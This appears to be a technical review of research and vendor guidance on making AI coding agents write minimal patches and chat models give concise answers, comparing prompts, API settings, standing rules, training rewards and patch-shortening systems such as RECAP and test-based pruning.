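Pass@1 rose in 40 of the 50 combinations, although the clause contains no information about the bug. A model that rewrites less has fewer chances to introduce a new error, which may explain the gain. Smaller open models gained more, with average Pass@1 rising from 78.8% to 82.8%.

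These tests favour the instruction because the right repair is always tiny. If a function's whole approach were wrong, the instruction might lead a model to patch the symptom and leave the cause. The benchmark contains no such functions, so it can't measure any harm the instruction would do in those cases.

### Why do such prompts seem to fail on repositories?

Luo and colleagues sorted 28 repair systems by whether their prompts asked for small patches. Systems with an explicit request changed 209% more lines than developers did, and systems with no request changed 191% more. Systems whose prompts only implied a preference for small patches changed 50% more. Luo and colleagues conclude that how a system produces its repair matters far more than how its prompt is worded.

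This conflicts less with the results on planted bugs than it first appears. Zhu and colleagues changed only one clause, whereas Luo and colleagues compared systems with different models and harnesses. A team whose agent writes large patches has more reason to ask for small ones, so the request could be helping even if the patches remain large. The low figure for implied preferences also suggests that other differences between the systems are responsible, since a hint is unlikely to work better than a direct instruction.

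The two studies also count different things. Zhu and colleagues measure changes to one function and ignore comments. Luo and colleagues count every changed line, including tests and scripts for reproducing the bug. Suppose an agent changes two lines of a function and adds a 40-line test file. It has kept nearly all of the original code, which is the aim of the preservation prompt, but the patch is 21 times as long as the two-line fix.

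The clause may also have less effect on longer tasks. In the planted-bug test, it comes at the end of a short prompt and the model replies once. A repository agent may read many files and revise its patch several times after seeing the clause. Neither study tested whether task length matters. A direct test would run one agent on the same repository tasks with and without the clause, and count code and tests separately.

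In another experiment, Luo and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write more concise versions of finished repository patches from four agents, giving it the issue and the relevant code with each patch. The average excess in changed lines fell from 242% to 18%. But the number of tasks resolved across the four agents also fell by 11%, from 1,300 to 1,158, because Sonnet sometimes removed code that the patches needed.

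### Asking for shorter answers

Poddar and colleagues tried several brevity prompts on 12 chat models. Some asked for a brief answer, while others gave a target length, showed examples of suitable answers or ruled out certain kinds of text, such as conversational phrases. One of the best prompts, which asked for only the minimal answer, made answers up to 88% shorter and reduced energy use by up to 58%.

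They also report that this prompt improved answer quality, but their measure, ROUGE-L F1, makes that almost inevitable. It combines precision and recall in the same way as F1@K, but counts matching words instead of facts.

If the reference is "George Orwell" and a model answers, "George Orwell wrote it, and it came out in 1949," recall is 2/2 but precision is only 2/10, so F1 is 0.33. Cutting the answer to "George Orwell" raises F1 to 1, although both answers are correct. The result is therefore good evidence that the short answers kept the essential content, but weak evidence that users would prefer them.

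In their test of extremely long answers, Feiglin and colleagues put a fixed reminder to be concise before each prompt. For most of the nine models, fewer answers then reached the length thresholds. Such a reminder could protect a company from unexpectedly large computing bills. But many of the test's prompts explicitly ask for long output, so a much shorter answer probably leaves part of the request undone.

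Brevity can also make answers worse in ways that a length count doesn't measure. As described earlier, instructions to be brief made 11 of 17 models worse at resisting misinformation, and a stored preference for short answers led models to omit some critical points. A more careful prompt would specify what the model must keep. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* includes a sample instruction to write concisely without omitting required evidence, reasoning or checks that the task is complete.

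OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* sets numerical limits on length, such as two sentences for answering a simple yes-or-no question with a short explanation. A developer can easily check whether a model has obeyed such a limit. However, the model might need a third sentence to correct a false assumption in the question.

### Settings for length and effort

OpenAI's API has had a verbosity setting since GPT-5, with low, medium and high levels. Medium is the default for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The setting gives the model a general range for output length, and prompts can still adjust the length within that range.

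The verbosity setting affects code as well as prose. At medium and high, GPT-5.4 writes longer, more structured code with explanations, and at low it writes shorter code with little commentary. OpenAI suggests low for focused jobs such as database queries and high for extensive refactoring. It says that lowering verbosity leaves the model's reasoning mostly the same, but that the more concise answer can be better or worse depending on the use. OpenAI gives no figures for how often each happens, so developers have to test the setting on their own tasks.

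Lowering Anthropic's effort setting isn't a reliable way to shorten Opus 5's visible answers. Anthropic recommends lowering it to save money and time, because Opus 5 performs well at low and medium effort with far fewer tokens. A company that lowers it might pay less while its customers still get answers that are just as long.

Anthropic recommends shortening answers with a brief instruction in the prompt. If the system prompt is long, a reminder near the end helps. Progress messages and saved documents need their own instructions. Describing the desired style tends to work better than listing what to avoid.

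A prompt may be equally poor at controlling reasoning. When Anthropic told Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating, the model still reasoned as much as usual at all but the lowest effort settings. Anthropic therefore recommends lowering the effort setting to reduce reasoning.

Developers can also set a hard limit on output tokens. This caps the cost, but it may cut off the output in the middle of a sentence or a function. Feiglin and colleagues note that strict limits can make answers worse.

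### Standing rules

Developers who see the same excess repeatedly can put a rule against it in the system prompt or in a project file that the agent reads at the start of each session. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which tend to overengineer, Anthropic suggests a block of such rules. Among other things, it tells the model:

- not to clean up surrounding code when fixing a bug
- not to add comments or type annotations to code it didn't change
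- to check data only where it enters the program, for example from a user or another company's service
- not to create a helper function for something that happens once

OpenAI also recommends explicit limits for some models. It warns that GPT-5.2 may write more code than a minimal design needs, and advises developers to forbid extra features and styling. *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra may test small changes more broadly than they require. It offers a sample rule against writing tests for low-impact, reversible changes when the tests would only mirror the code.

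In July 2026, Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for newer models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic reported no measurable loss on its coding evaluations (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026).

One reason was that the rules were sometimes wrong. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would occasionally prevent a useful one. But a user may want detailed documentation, and complex code may need a longer explanation. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented.

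Another reason was that some instructions conflicted. Anthropic found requests in which one instruction called for appropriate documentation and another banned comments. Claude could usually infer what the user wanted, but doing so took more reasoning.

Some of the removed text had little to do with excess. Anthropic also deleted repeated instructions about tools and moved its guidance on code review and verification into separate files that Claude opens when needed. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that most rules against overengineering were useless. The statement about evaluations also doesn't show that the patches stayed equally small, because if the evaluations record only whether code works, they could miss an increase in needless code.

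Anthropic still recommends a scope rule for Opus 5, one of the models that received the shorter prompt. Under this rule, the model should deliver what the user asked for and mention a better approach in one sentence without switching to it. This is compatible with the shorter prompt if developers use rules to correct faults they have seen and delete them when a new model no longer needs them. For project files, Anthropic suggests a brief description of the codebase followed mainly by its unusual features, leaving out anything the model could learn from the code.

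An outdated instruction against lists and headings can also make Fable 5.1 leave out structure that the reader needs, because it already uses less formatting than earlier models. OpenAI advises developers to save "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions and, for matters of judgement, to explain how to decide.

### Training models to make small edits

Training could make small edits the default, so developers wouldn't have to ask for them. Zhu and colleagues compared four training methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 4,141 programs with planted bugs. They tested the model on the types of bug it had seen in training and on 20 new types.

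- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the reference repairs.
- A second version of fine-tuning used the model's own successful repairs, choosing those with the smallest edits.
- Preference training taught it to favour its smallest successful repair over its largest.
- Reinforcement learning had it write 16 repairs for each program and made the ones with higher rewards more likely.

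| Training method | Pass@1, familiar bug types | Pass@1, new bug types | Excess edit distance, new bug types | Change in general coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| Imitating its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

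The model that imitated reference repairs seems to have learned to undo particular changes rather than to find bugs in general. Its seemingly ideal excess on new bug types was measured only on the repairs that passed, which were fewer than half. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test, also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning gave the best balance, with small edits and no loss of general coding ability.

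The reward for reinforcement learning combined correctness and edit size:

```
reward = 0.1 − E    if the repair passes the tests
reward = −0.2       if the repair fails
```

E is the excess edit distance. A repair that matches the reference gets a reward of 0.1, and one with an excess of 0.05 gets 0.05. The earlier example, a correct repair with 60 unnecessary tokens, has an excess of 0.585, so its reward is −0.485. Any working repair with an excess above 0.3 gets a lower reward than a broken one.

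This penalty is harsher than most developers would choose, since they would rather have a bulky fix than none, but it didn't reduce Pass@1 in this experiment. The full reward did better on both measures than a reward for correctness alone, which gave a Pass@1 of 73.5% and an excess of 0.189. Even a reward for small edits alone reached a Pass@1 of 77.5%, because in this dataset a repair close to the reference is usually correct. Rewarding only small edits wouldn't work for a new feature, which has many valid designs and no known smallest edit.

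Zhu and colleagues also tried adding cognitive complexity to the reward, but the excess rose to 0.151. They suggest that complexity is too coarse a measure for such small repairs.

Training only a small set of added parameters worked almost as well as retraining the whole model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that making minimal edits is mostly a preference and requires little new skill. The success of their one-clause prompt also supports this conclusion.

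The preference also carried over to real bugs in Java, which wasn't used in the training. The 4B model's average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while the share of bugs it fixed went from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14B model, the average edit shrank from 40.3 tokens to 34.5, and the share fixed went from 14.9% to 14.5%. Both models fixed so few of the bugs that these results are weak evidence of what the training would do to a leading model.

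Two other methods have similar aims. PRepair, from Ke, Zhang and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that accounts for the size of the edit. PAFT, which Zhu and colleagues cite as related work, fine-tunes models to preserve existing code.

Luo and colleagues tested PRepair on whole repositories, giving it the same issues and code that four agents had worked on. It resolved 49 to 102 fewer tasks than each agent. The reward for small edits may not have caused this gap. PRepair had to write each fix without seeing the agent's patch, and it uses a small model trained on single functions, which might have done just as badly without the reward.

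Fine-tuning on short examples doesn't always make chat answers shorter. Poddar and colleagues trained Phi-3 mini on answers from two datasets, and its answers became about 25% longer relative to the references. They suggest the training may have interfered with the model's ability to stop. Phi-3 mini already wrote extremely long answers, so other models might respond differently.

Goel and colleagues recommend removing unneeded code from example runs before using them for training. This is sensible because agents write most of their surplus code as part of the fix. But relying on tests alone to decide what to remove is risky. A third of the code blocks in developers' own patches counted as unneeded when judged by tests, and a model trained on patches without those blocks might learn to leave out behaviour that users want.

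### Shortening finished patches

An alternative is to let an agent solve the problem as usual and shorten the patch afterwards. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5, a 27-billion-parameter model, to do the shortening. Their system, RECAP, gives the model the issue, the relevant code and the agent's patch, and the model returns a shorter patch.

Much of the training data came from concise developer patches that another language model had inflated. Qwen3.5 learned to turn the inflated versions back into the originals. Some examples were already concise and should have been left unchanged. A second stage of preference training taught the model to favour the developers' patches over its own poorer attempts.

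The table shows how many of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks each agent resolved before and after shortening.

| Agent | Original patches | Shortened by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shortened by RECAP | Working patches RECAP broke | Failing patches RECAP repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 215 | 258 | 27 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | 333 | 303 | 357 | 19 | 43 |
| Moatless | 354 | 310 | 350 | 28 | 24 |
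| OpenHands | 359 | 330 | 363 | 19 | 23 |

RECAP resolved 28 more tasks overall, repairing 121 failing patches but breaking 93 of the 1,300 working ones, or about 7%. A developer who already has a working patch risks having it broken and has nothing to repair. The repairs matter to someone who doesn't yet know whether the patch works.

The preference training was essential. Without any special training, Qwen3.5 lost 42 to 50 tasks on every agent except Agentless. Imitation alone increased the losses to between 60 and 74 tasks, because the model cut too much. In a quite different experiment, Zhu and colleagues also found that imitation was the weakest way to teach small edits.

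RECAP can reorganise code as well as delete it. In one patch, it replaced the agent's four nearly identical `if` blocks, each handling one security setting, with a single loop that did the same job. Some of the reduction may come from deleting useful tests, which would improve RECAP's conciseness score because Luo and colleagues count test files in the size of a patch.

Developers can make the process more cautious. In one mode, an LLM judge first decides whether a patch is safe to shorten, which reduced broken patches from 93 to 74. Another mode runs the tests and restores the original patch if the shorter one fails. Each agent then resolved 23 to 42 more tasks than before, and the average excess in changed lines was 19%.

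That last result overstates how well the mode would work in everyday use. The mode relies on the benchmark's own tests, including those that check for the correct fix, and returns whichever version passes. A developer working on a new bug usually has only the project's existing tests and any the agent has written.

### Removing unneeded blocks

Goel and colleagues tested three ways to clean up a patch without using the benchmark's tests. The simplest, stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed, raised the average necessity precision of the affected patches only from 0.700 to 0.710, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

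In a self-audit, the agent must justify each block of its finished patch or remove it. Test-based pruning reverts each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass.

The researchers judged both methods with their stricter oracle, which also counts a block as needed if it produces behaviour found in the developer's version. Precision here is the share of removed blocks that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded blocks that the method removed. For a batch of patches with 100 unneeded blocks:

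```
unneeded blocks removed = 100 × recall
all blocks removed = unneeded blocks removed / precision
```

Self-audit has a recall of 35.5% and a precision of 65.7%. For every 100 unneeded blocks, it would therefore remove about 54 blocks in total (35.5/0.657), of which about 36 would be unneeded and 18 needed. The table gives the same calculation for pruning, with rounded figures.

| Result for 100 unneeded blocks | Self-audit | Pruning with the agent's and existing tests | Pruning with the agent's tests only |
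|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded blocks removed | 36 | 67 | 67 |
| Unneeded blocks left | 64 | 33 | 33 |
| Needed blocks removed by mistake | 18 | 78 | 101 |
| All blocks removed | 54 | 145 | 168 |
| Patches that still pass the benchmark's tests | 98.2% | 89.1% | 86.6% |

Pruning with both sets of tests removes nearly twice as many unneeded blocks as self-audit, but over four times as many needed ones. The comparison is only approximate because the rates come from different sets of patches, 6,345 for self-audit and 2,495 for pruning. The pruning set is smaller mainly because the other patches had no separate test command or failed an initial check.

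Judging from the study's totals, the self-audit patches contain about 500 needed blocks for every 100 unneeded ones, and the pruning patches contain about 750. Self-audit would therefore wrongly remove about 4% of the needed blocks, and pruning about 10%.

Some of these mistakes wouldn't show up in the pass rate. Suppose an agent's patch handles an empty search term, as the developer's does, and no test covers that case. Pruning removes the code and the patch still passes, but users who submit an empty search may get an error.

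Self-audit is the safer choice for automatic cleanup, since a reviewer can delete surplus code but may never notice that useful code is missing. Pruning could still produce a list of suggested deletions for a person to check. The reviewer would have to examine 145 blocks to find 67 that could be deleted, which may be worthwhile for code that people will maintain for years but not for a script they will run once.

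Better tests would make pruning safer, because most of its mistakes involve behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's existing tests cover. Using both sets instead of the agent's alone raised precision from 39.6% to 46.3% with almost no change in recall. A developer who considers an agent's tests excessive therefore has a reason to keep them at least until pruning is finished.
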